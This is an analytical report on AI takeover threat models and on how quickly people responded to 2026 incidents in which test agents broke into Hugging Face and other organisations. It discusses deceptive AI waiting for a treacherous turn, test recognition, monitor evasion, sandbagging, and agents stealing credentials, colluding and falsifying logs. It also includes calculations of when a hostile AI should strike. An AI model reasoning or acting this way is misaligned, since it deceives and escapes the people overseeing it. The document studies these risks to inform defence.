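In one scenario, a weak AI has goals that conflict with those of its developers. It understands that they would correct it or switch it off if they knew, so it cooperates for now to protect those goals. It may also hide some of its abilities to avoid alarming anyone. The developers take its good behaviour as evidence that it is safe and give it more freedom. As it becomes more capable, it gets better at seeming cooperative, and its record of good behaviour grows longer. Eventually it judges that people can no longer stop it, and it turns on them.

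On this account, good behaviour while the AI is weak is poor evidence of good intentions, because a hostile system would behave well too. Unless people had discovered the deception earlier, the first sign of hostility would be the AI turning against them, and the transition time would be close to zero even if the AI had taken decades to develop.

Bostrom also considered a version in which the AI has no secret plan. An AI that aims to please its sponsor might at first be able to do so only by being useful. Later it becomes capable enough to implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain, which satisfies the goal more fully. Nobody could have found a hostile intention beforehand, because the AI had not yet thought of using electrodes.

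### Models that recognise tests

A system that behaves well only while people are watching must be able to tell when they are. In one OpenAI training run in 2025, the rate at which a model showed signs of recognising tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. METR observed that Sol, a more recent model, was well aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's November 2026 safety report, in which OpenAI found more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. According to thezvi, monitors that saw both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

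An honest model may also notice that a task looks artificial, so recognising a test is not evidence of bad intentions. But passing a test proves less if the model recognised it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is hostile, and that harmless models always pass. If a hostile model fails 90% of the time, a pass reduces the chance that the model is hostile to about 2%. If a hostile model recognises the test and fails only 10% of the time, a pass reduces that chance only to about 18%.

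A model might also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra did this on tests of its knowledge of biological weapons. Some of its scores fell slightly, and two experts found it weak at thinking up threats, but another outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. Sandbagging could explain these mixed results, but so could ordinary differences between tests, and nobody has shown that the model was holding back.

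### The case for expecting warning shots

Rohin Shah gave the best-known argument that people would get a warning, in AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He guessed, very roughly, a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those most worried about the long-term future. His most important reason was that AI would probably develop gradually, so systems would fail in smaller ways before they could fail catastrophically.

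Shah could hardly imagine an AI causing extinction without deceiving people, because they would otherwise notice and switch it off. He would be very surprised if nobody had first seen deception in a less harmful case. He expected people to investigate if a system deliberately withheld information. His interviewer suggested that they might mistake deception for an ordinary malfunction. Shah admitted that he had no particular argument against this, though it didn't seem likely to him. He also mentioned an exception, in which people gradually hand the running of the economy to AI and lose control without being deceived.

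The AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls a similar idea a "sordid stumble". A system with bad values would reveal them through a clumsy early attempt, before it had learned to hide them. Children who lie give themselves away for much the same reason, because they are willing to lie before they are good at it.

### Why a system might wait

The main reply is that a system able to judge its chances would not make a clumsy takeover attempt. Kokotajlo distinguishes between the abilities to take over the world, to deceive people, and to know whether a takeover would succeed. All three could improve gradually, but if a system learned to deceive people and judge its chances before it could take over, its first attempt would probably work.

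How long an AI waits before attempting a takeover depends on what it expects to happen in the meantime. Suppose an AI that cares only about a successful takeover has a 20% chance of success today and would have a 90% chance in a year. If people replace it before then, it has no chance. It does better to wait if its chance of still being in use in a year is above about 22%, since 0.22 × 90% is about 20%. If that chance is lower, it does better to try now, even though it has an 80% chance of failing.

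Companies replace their models often. Anthropic finished training three between July and October 2026, so a hostile system today might have a strong reason to act early. But its successor may have the same hidden goal, according to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, because a company usually builds its next model with similar methods and increasingly with help from the current one. The older system would then lose little by being replaced and could leave the attempt to its successor.

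Hubinger also argues that a group of copies is less likely to give itself away than a group of unrelated systems. If ten unrelated systems each had a 30% chance of giving themselves away, there would be a 97% chance that at least one did. If all ten were copies that made the same decision, the chance would still be 30%. Copies could also act together at the best moment, and people would find it much harder to recover from that than from one system acting alone.

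Shah replied that a deceptive system may be unable to hide its deception, and that researchers might expose it even if it never tried anything. He also asked why such a system would deceive people only about taking over the world. If it also lied about smaller matters, it would have many more chances to get caught. The two disagreed partly because Shah counted deception that researchers caught during training as a warning, whereas Hubinger doubted that it would have the same effect as a real accident. A laboratory finding may convince experts but not a government.

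### What happened in 2026

Shah and Goertzel predicted that bad behaviour would appear early, and their prediction has held up well. Models cheated on tests and broke rules while they were still too weak to take over anything, and people caught them. According to METR, the incidents OpenAI reported to it included attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared such incidents, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse.

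The same events are weaker evidence about Bostrom's scenario. AISI attributed the rule-breaking it saw in July to persistence on hard tasks, and a model that cheats to finish its work is not waiting for a chance to seize power. A system that was successfully waiting would not appear in the record. Some models did misbehave before they could hide it, but these incidents can't show that every dangerous model would.

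AISI's July tests also count a little against the idea that copies of a model all behave alike. Mythos 5 broke rules in only about a fifth of its runs, so identical copies did different things. A flaw that appears in one run out of five is much easier to find than one that stays hidden in all of them. But chance and differences between tasks may have less effect on a system that deliberately follows a long-term plan.

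In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) discusses warning shots as part of how people might correct dangerous systems, but cautions that recognising a problem does not solve it. His argument allows for AI systems that seek power and cause over a trillion dollars of damage without permanently disempowering humanity, which would leave people a chance to respond. When he published the report, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and he later raised it to more than 10%.

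Shah was optimistic partly because he expected developers to find the cause of a failure, not just hide the symptom and release the system again. He gave the example of fairness, where evidence that AI systems treated people unequally had led to a lot of research, although companies kept using the systems in the meantime. The results for GPT-6.2 Astra are not encouraging, because although it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work.

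If a later model misbehaved much less, its developers might have fixed the cause, or training might have taught the model to avoid getting caught. METR says it could become more worried if future models show far fewer visible faults. It says evaluators can't tell the two explanations apart with ordinary pre-release tests, and thinks they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

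## What it takes to turn capability into control

An AI that people underestimate still has to turn its abilities into power before they stop it. It runs on chips that people own, in buildings they can enter, and on electricity they can cut off. To become dominant, it needs computing power that its opponents can't reach or don't dare destroy, workers or robots to keep the machines running, and a way to withstand armies or control them. How long that takes depends on how much of the world's resources the AI needs and how strong its rivals are.

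### The case for a single winner

Bostrom argued that one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage if it got far enough ahead of the others. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a later instalment of her reading-group guide, summarises his reasoning. In the historical cases he looked at, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If a takeoff lasted three months and the runner-up was six months behind, the leader would have a superintelligence before the runner-up's takeoff began. Longer takeoffs would overlap, but the runner-up could still be far weaker at the end if growth was accelerating. A rival three months behind has an eighth of the leader's ability if ability doubles every month, but about one eight-thousandth if it doubles every week.

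Bostrom also expected an AI to be more willing than a human group to use such an advantage, partly because people are more cautious about gambles.

Christiano, in a guest contribution to the guide, replied that new technologies rarely give a small group so much power. They usually spread because inventors gain more by selling them widely than by keeping them secret. A small group with better technology also does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its advantage is large enough to make up for its size. He estimated that a project with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. That would make its work worth $10 trillion a year, about a tenth of world output. In the discussion below the guide, he added that a 1,000-fold jump would leave the project smaller than the world's militaries. He thought a 10,000-fold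 jump was conceivable but unlikely.

AI projects have grown since 2014, so they now need a smaller jump. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) cites worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure of about $410 billion a year in late 2025. A company with a quarter of that budget would need about a 100-fold jump to reach $10 trillion.

### How long the growth would take

A system that starts with 0.01% of the world's resources and wants 50% must multiply its holdings by 5,000, which takes about 12.3 doublings. At one doubling a year, that is about 12 years, and at one a month, about one year. This assumes that the rest of the world stands still and that the system takes over existing resources. If it creates new ones instead, it needs about one more doubling, because its own growth increases the total. It needs longer still if everyone else is growing too. The table shows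 how long a system that creates its own resources would take to match the rest of the world:

| System's resources double every | Rest of the world stands still | Rest doubles every four years | Rest doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| month | 1.1 years | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |
| three months | 3.3 years | 3.5 years | 4.4 years |
| year | 13 years | 18 years | never |

Few physical resources can double in a month. Sytsma reports that a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years to build and a chip factory 2.5 to 6.5 years. Robots might speed up construction, but someone has to build them first. An AI can copy itself quickly, but the copies need chips that already exist. A system that doubled its power every month would therefore mostly have to take over what people had already built.

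An AI might also gain a large share of the world's power without acquiring anything new. Christiano imagined a company that holds 0.01% of the world's resources and ends up with 90% because the research capacity it already owns suddenly becomes far more valuable than everything else. He thought this was not too likely, since the change would have to surprise almost everyone.

### Taking over a few critical assets

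A system may not need half the world's resources. One member of the reading group objected to Christiano's figure because a small, well-chosen part of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, could be enough. Growing from 0.01% to 1% takes 6.6 doublings, about half as many as it takes to reach 50%. The project could also steal what others produce.

Christiano answered that stealing works only for a project that is better at stealing than the rest of the world. He thought AI was more suited to production than to war, so governments were more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company was to plunder the world. His argument was more convincing in 2014 than it is now, because AI has become very good at hacking, as AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed. But an AI can use a hacked machine only until the owner notices and unplugs it, and armies still consist largely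 of people who have to agree to follow orders.

The European conquests of the early 16th century are the usual evidence that a small force can overcome a much larger society. Kokotajlo's *Cortes Pizarro and Afonso as precedents for takeover* describes how the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque set out to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean so that nobody else could trade there. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and he completed the plan by 1513. Critics reply that he mostly conquered trading ports, not civilisations. His campaign illustrates how much power a few key assets can bring, but that power fell far short of complete domination.

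Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro conquered empires, each with a few hundred Spaniards. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, the Inca ruler Atahualpa had about 40,000 men nearby and felt he had little to fear. The Spaniards ambushed him, collected an enormous ransom and executed him in 1533. They took the Inca city of Cuzco the same year, with help from local peoples.

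Firepower and horses helped the Spaniards, but so did divisions within the empires and, in Mexico, disease. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* describes how smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital in 1521 and badly weakened its army before Cortés captured the city. Sceptics in the reading group added that the Spanish side had far more than a few hundred fighters, because many local rebels joined them. Kokotajlo answers that an AI would find allies too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and somehow in charge at the end. He also argues that disease played no part in Afonso's success.

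These cases show that a small group can beat a divided society that misjudges it. Kokotajlo chose three successes, so they are poor evidence of how often that happens. An AI would also start without soldiers or ships of its own. Cortés captured the Aztec capital about two years after landing on the coast. The Aztecs knew he was there and even drove him out of the city once, but they still lost, so noticing a threat early and fighting back may not be enough to stop it.

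### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs with only human-level skills could take over if there were enough of them. He defines "defeat" as AIs being able to kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He thinks humanity has "a civilization-level problem" if an AI population about as large as the human one wants to disempower it.

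An AI could have so many copies because training it takes far more computing power than running one copy. When training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run copies. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a critique of Karnofsky's argument, puts his figure at up to hundreds of millions of human-level AIs running for a year. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by about 2027 the resources used to train a model could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. A million copies working 168 hours a week at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as 42 million people working 40 hours a week. At a hundred times human speed, they would match 420 million.

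The copies are much less dangerous if they don't work together. Grace points out that the copies of an AI could have more ability in total than all of humanity and still not hold a decisive strategic advantage, because different people might control them. A million copies answering customers' questions, for example, are not a coordinated force. The copies would also have to act through people and machines, and Amodei acknowledges that the physical world's response time may slow them down. Until they had secured their data centres or spread to others, people could stop them by shutting those centres down. The critique's author doubts that such large numbers matter much to Karnofsky's argument but still finds an AI takeover plausible.

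### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep capable AI from gaining much power. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that AI gains power only as people put it to use. Putting earlier technologies to use took decades, because organisations had to change too. Electricity barely raised productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until factory owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines. AI may be spreading no faster. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

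Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but developers of self-driving cars needed more than two decades because they could not safely let early versions practise on busy roads. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays in other high-stakes work, and regulators can enforce them.

Slow adoption limits what a hostile system can reach. If no AI runs a country's power stations, an AI can't take control of them just by disobeying. But a hostile system could break into a company that had never bought AI. The firms that develop AI have also adopted it much faster than most. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis, so their argument gives little reassurance about the weapons that would matter most in an open conflict.

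### How large a lead must be

Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that even a gradual takeoff could produce a single winner. He claimed that at several times since the Industrial Revolution, one country could have conquered the entire world of 30 years earlier. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. Christiano expected the future to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that pace, Kokotajlo reasoned, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would give as much advantage as a 30-year lead did then. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology today. He gave at least a 30% chance that one project or AI would be able to take over the world in such a takeoff.

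Rivals might copy the leader, but Kokotajlo didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up as much as research, since people and their institutions would work much as they do now. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build its first bomb. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology secret, but secrets leak much more easily from a whole economy than from one company.

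In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), Kokotajlo later explained that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time, a flaw his critics had missed. If the leader has 90 secret ideas and its rival discovers 30 a year, the leader is three years ahead. But if all research speeds up tenfold, the rival needs less than four months to find those ideas, and the leader would need 900 to stay three years ahead.

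If every project kept all its discoveries to itself, the leader's lead in time would stay the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they remain three seconds apart. But if most of the leader's progress comes from public research, its rivals benefit just as much and its lead in time shrinks. A project that is three years ahead when takeoff begins would then lose most of that lead before research became fast enough for three years to be decisive. Keeping the full lead would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

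Although Kokotajlo gave up the argument, he still thinks a company that did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get far enough ahead to become dominant. The software feedback loop makes this easier to imagine, because a company whose AI does most of its research depends less on public discoveries. Christiano agrees that a major country could get far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replies that a company wouldn't have to fight a government because it could take one over through lobbying and activism, perhaps after its own AI had taken over the company.

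### Rivals that stay close behind

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether any single step in AI capability would be decisive. (The paper uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI at least as good as the best people at every kind of thinking.) Supporters of a race to AGI seem to imagine a level of AI that would defeat anyone just one level behind. But a decisive advantage may require a much larger gap, such as level 30 against level 15. In that case, a project could reach every level first and still never dominate its rivals, if they were always only two or three levels behind.

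Rivals can stay close to the leader by training their own models on the answers of the leader's model, or by stealing that model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which a company at the top level could resist the best-equipped state attackers. AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and no quick fix would raise them to 4 or 5 within a few months. A country that was falling behind might also sabotage or bomb a data centre, which would probably halt development there almost instantly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that a strong software feedback loop could still create a large lead.

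Stealing AI systems helps preserve the balance of power between countries, but it doesn't necessarily help people keep control of AI. Stealing a hostile system creates a second copy of it, which the thief may guard less carefully than the developers did. Close rivals protect people only if humans control the rivals' AIs.

### When an early lead lasts

Sytsma's RAND report uses an economic model to work out when one bloc of countries could turn an early lead in AI into lasting economic dominance over another. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in the hardware available to run it. Better AI encourages wider use, and the experience gained from wider use improves the AI. The extra income pays for more hardware. When hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly, the lead keeps growing if

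β × ρ > λx × λz.

β measures how strongly wider use improves the AI, and ρ measures how strongly improvements to the AI widen its use. λx and λz are the yearly rates at which the gaps in quality and in use would change on their own, and they are negative when the follower is catching up. If both gaps would shrink on their own at a rate of 0.2 a year, the right-hand side is 0.04. With β and ρ both at 0.1, the left-hand side is 0.01 and the lead fades. With both at 0.3, it is 0.09 and the lead keeps growing, even though the follower is still copying the leader.

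Nobody knows most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with random values from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. In about 20% of the runs, the lead was the kind that eventually fades. In 39% to 62%, depending on the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining runs, the lead grew so slowly that after 20 years the leader was, on average, only about 30% richer than the follower.

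About 96% of the hundredfold gaps arose in runs where a lead in AI quality was self-reinforcing (λx was positive). These gaps took about ten years to open on average. Once the leader was five times richer than the follower, a strong effort by the follower to restrict the leader's chips and slow its research prevented a hundredfold gap in only about 12% of these cases, compared with 93% of the cases where λx was negative.

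The percentages depend heavily on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so five-eighths of the runs had a self-reinforcing lead built in. The ten years also reflect his choices, because even at the top of the range, a gap in quality takes more than a year to double on its own. The simulations therefore can't show what would happen in a takeoff lasting weeks. Sytsma also assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that people keep it under control. His results are more useful as a warning that a lead can become permanent without a sudden jump in ability, and that rivals do much better if they act early.

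### Nuclear weapons

Even an enormous economic lead might not let one country control another that has nuclear weapons. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in November 2025, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's. The United States still can't force Russia to give up what it cares about most, because Russia could threaten nuclear war.

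This protection depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one. To remove it, an attacker could destroy all the other side's weapons at once, cut the links between its leaders and their forces, or build defences that stop the missiles. Winter-Levy and his colleague Nikita Lalwani think hacking those links may be the most plausible of the three.

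Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The ocean is vast, seawater blocks radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. Each can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker would have to destroy every submarine. If a country had ten at sea and the attacker had a 95% chance of destroying each, independently of the others, the chance of destroying all ten would be only about 60%. At 99% each, it would be about 90%. Defenders can make the search harder with cheap tricks, such as playing recordings of submarines underwater or hiding mobile launchers among decoys. An attacker also can't test the whole plan on the real target.

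Nuclear weapons are a better defence against a country that uses AI than against the AI itself. Governments are deterred from attacking because they have cities to lose, but an AI might care only about the data centres and power stations it needs. If it took power from inside a country, that country's own missiles would be of little use, since no government wants to bomb its own territory. But other countries could still use their nuclear weapons against the AI, so it could not dominate the world until it had dealt with those weapons.

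Winter-Levy thinks much depends on whether AI gives one side an advantage faster than other countries can adapt. They would see an attacker filling the ocean with sensors or building huge missile defences, and would probably have time to respond. But if AI suddenly got much better at analysing intelligence that a country already collects, it might locate mobile launchers without anyone else knowing. Even in a fast takeoff, he expects armed forces to need time to test such a system and change their plans before they trust it with a nuclear attack. An AI that already controlled the forces might skip those steps, and the countries it threatened would have no reason to move their launchers if they didn't know it had found them.

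## How long people take to notice, decide and act

People could stop an AI from taking power only if they responded in time, whatever method it used. Over several months in 2026, AI agents that companies were training or testing got into the computers of real organisations. Many of the dates are now public, which allows a first measurement of how long people take to respond.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

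The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It had switched off some safeguards and meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. According to METR's *Hugging Face incident report* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that about 700 of them joined the attack, most often to learn how the test was scored so they could cheat.

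Hugging Face responded within days. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which runs from 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. The agents spent the first part of that period on other organisations' computers, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the start of the compromise of Hugging Face's live systems to 11 July. Once the agents could run commands on one machine there, they gained administrator access to several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours.

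It is unclear exactly when Hugging Face noticed the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it, which would put detection on about Saturday 11 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, places detection "earlier this week", which suggests Monday. On either account, the company shut the agents out less than two and a half days after they first extracted data from its systems.

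AI helped with the first two steps. Hugging Face's monitoring uses a language model to pick real threats out of the daily noise. Its staff also used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a job that would usually have taken days. Commercial models refused to help because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker, so the staff switched to an open model on their own machines. After this analysis, the staff knew what the attacker had done but not whose agents it was using.

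### How OpenAI found out

OpenAI took much longer, although it had seen signs of trouble well before the attack. On 26 May agents in a training run got onto the internet without permission, and around the same time an internal team noticed unauthorised access and messages between agents. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to agents in a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

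On 4 July the agents overloaded and crashed an internal service that supplied them with software. Staff restoring it the next day discovered that agents had taken administrator control. Staff opened a security incident and had a rebuilt version online about five and a half hours later. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and shortly after midnight on 8 July agents were back on the internet through a previously unknown weakness.

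OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. After Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this inquiry to 16 July, based on a conference talk, while OpenAI's later report gives 17 July.

The alert that finally led to a response came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own network. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for the tool that sent the alert.

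The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had stolen them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an internal OpenAI machine. Each company had held part of the evidence for days, and they identified the attacker only by sharing what they had found. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role publicly on 21 July.

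### Intervals in six cases

At least four other cases from 2026 have usable dates. OpenAI's agents gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The company knew by August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations during tests that began in April. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Can Say No?* that Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, by scanning about 141,000 test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. An incident involving Google's Gemini happened in May but was confirmed only in September. In the last case, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a network filter on 20 September and asked an outside chatbot questions.

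The table lists the events inside OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face separately because different people responded to each. A dash marks a step without a firm date.

| Case | Began | Noticed | Traced to its cause | Stopped | Disclosed | From start to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents inside OpenAI's network | 26 May | about 26 May | 19–20 July | from 19 July | 21 July | 56 days |
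| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July | 11–13 July | 20 July | 13 July | 16 July | 5 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | by August | – | – | 10 September, to the government | 84 days |
| Anthropic's test breaches | April | 21–30 July | – | – | 30 July | 3 to 4 months |
| Gemini | May | – | – | – | September | 3 to 5 months |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September | – | – | – | by 25 September | up to 5 days |

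Acting was the quickest step. OpenAI rebuilt a compromised service in an evening and began ending its test runs on the afternoon of the alert. The UK's AI Security Institute stopped its own agents within an hour that month. Completing the shutdown took OpenAI longer. It shut down the research model and related models by 23 July, stopped all training and use of the model on 25 July, and on 29 July found another version still running.

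Most of the delay came from people not understanding the signs they saw. OpenAI's staff had evidence on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, and each time they underestimated the problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a finding by a United Nations scientific panel that engineers saw the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its wider significance until July. The shutdown came 54 days after the first sighting.

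Even a prompt decision could delay action by weeks. On 27 June, the staff on call promptly decided to let the run continue, and the tests went on for most of the next 22 days. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. OpenAI was also slow to tell outsiders. It knew about the Medicare access for 10 to 40 days before the Australian government did, depending on when in August it found out.

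### Pauses, a shelved release and official action

The companies' larger decisions came weeks after the July attack. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted hacking tests with outside partners and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

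OpenAI's reaction to the September incident was faster and broader. The Press Trust of India reported that the company stopped the affected run and, by 25 September, was pausing all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites. OpenAI set no end date, but said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. Three days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests. In November OpenAI published a safety report on the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

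Governments moved more slowly than companies. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police by 16 July. An American senator opened an inquiry in early September, and the UN panel published its first brief on the incident on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure. That week the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. On 29 September six technology companies signed a voluntary, non-binding White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. A day later, an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed an investigation of the leading AI companies. According to Axios, the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the July attack, so it can't be counted as a response.

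### Why these intervals could mislead

The figures may overstate how long people would take to respond in a real emergency. Until July 2026, few people expected a test to turn into an attack on another company, and an agent misbehaving on an internal network did not look urgent. People also respond faster after an earlier incident has alarmed them. Anthropic's earliest breach had gone unreported for at least 11 weeks when OpenAI made its disclosure, but Anthropic then found and published its own cases within nine days. In September, OpenAI paused most of its advanced work within five days of an incident that did much less damage.

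OpenAI has since set a much shorter target. Monitors that read its models' written reasoning are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI believes this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but nobody outside the company has tested the claim.

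On the other hand, the agents made the responders' job unusually easy. They drew attention to themselves by overloading a service, and they weren't trying to take power or outlast a response. Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack largely because it recovered their logs from a machine they had used as a base. Greenblatt found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. But more than 7% of the transcripts he and his colleagues studied contained deliberately false records of what an agent had done, mostly to test a way to fool the automatic scorer. If agents falsified records to mislead investigators, tracing an attack could take far longer.

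Cotra, who was one of the investigators, is more pessimistic in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She thinks the agents could easily have concealed more if they had been trying to fool people. She expects that by about February 2027, agents will probably be able to keep a secret deployment of themselves running inside an AI company. Such a deployment could weaken the monitoring meant to find it and recruit newer models as they arrived. She therefore doubts that people will get another warning as clear as this one. Her forecast goes well beyond what the agents did in July, but the stolen monitoring credentials show that weakening the monitoring is not far-fetched.

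The table also omits cases that nobody has discovered, which are likely to be the ones that take longest to notice. Suppose ten incidents began on 1 June and people notice one of them at the end of each month for ten months. By 1 December they know of six, with an average delay of 3.5 months, while the average for all ten is 5.5 months. Anthropic's cases would have been missing from such a list for longer if OpenAI's disclosure had not prompted a search.

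The record also depends heavily on the companies' own accounts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The investigators didn't assess OpenAI's response or check its report. The dates in May and June and the hours on 19 July therefore come mainly from OpenAI's own account, though the company had little reason to invent a history of missed signals.

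### Corrective feedback and competition for power

A single response time can't settle how quickly an AI would have to become dominant, because people's response to one failure can change the next. In his argument about power-seeking AI, Joe Carlsmith describes this process as corrective feedback. AI systems fail, people notice the harm, and they respond by fixing the systems, restricting them or refusing to use them. If the corrections work, the next failure is smaller or easier to contain. A series of alarming incidents could then leave society safer, just as plane crashes have led to safer aviation.

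Feedback of this kind can fail even when everybody sees the problem. A fix may only hide the symptom, or may fail on the next generation of systems. Some companies or countries may also keep using systems that others have withdrawn, because the systems are profitable or because a rival has them. Rosenbacke and colleagues make the point about rivals when discussing the pauses of 2026. They argue that each company can slow only its own work, and that a company that stops alone may lose its place without making the world safer.

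The speed of correction matters because the systems change while people work on the fix. If ability doubles every four months, a correction that takes 54 days arrives when the newest systems are about 36% more capable than those that failed. One that takes a year arrives when they are eight times as capable.

If correction fails, a competition for power follows. Carlsmith considers the possibility that many misaligned systems might seek power at once, sometimes against one another, while people oppose them with money, laws, weapons and AI systems that still obey them. The systems' abilities matter only relative to those of their opponents. In his 2021 report, he put the chance at 40% that misaligned power-seeking would permanently disempower nearly everyone, given that it had already done more than a trillion dollars of damage, so he thought it somewhat more likely than not that people could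 still recover from a very large failure. The number is a personal judgement, and the incidents of 2026 are little evidence of whether it is too high or too low, because no agent in them was competing for power.

### A framework for loss of control

Emergency planners have begun to work out what such a recovery would involve. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers incidents in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. He divides the costly ones into accidents, such as automated systems reacting to one another too fast for people to follow, and adversarial incidents, in which an AI works against the response. Each kind has three classes of severity:

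| Class | Scale of the response | Measures against an adversary | Measures in an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | up to a single data centre | closer monitoring, isolating the system | automatic kill switches, human checkpoints |
| 1 | substantial limits on infrastructure | cutting networks, denying computing power | emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators |
| 2 | widespread emergency shutdown | turning off power and production | shutdowns across several countries |

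The July attack was not a loss of control in this sense, and OpenAI needed only Class 0 measures to stop the agents on its own network. In the framework, a much more capable system would operate independently for a short window after escaping while still depending on computers that people could identify, because it had not yet acquired spare ones elsewhere. Responders could cut off a few machines during that window, but afterwards they might have to disable whole networks without knowing exactly where the system was. Gruetzemacher gives no length for the window, which would depend on how quickly the system could spread.

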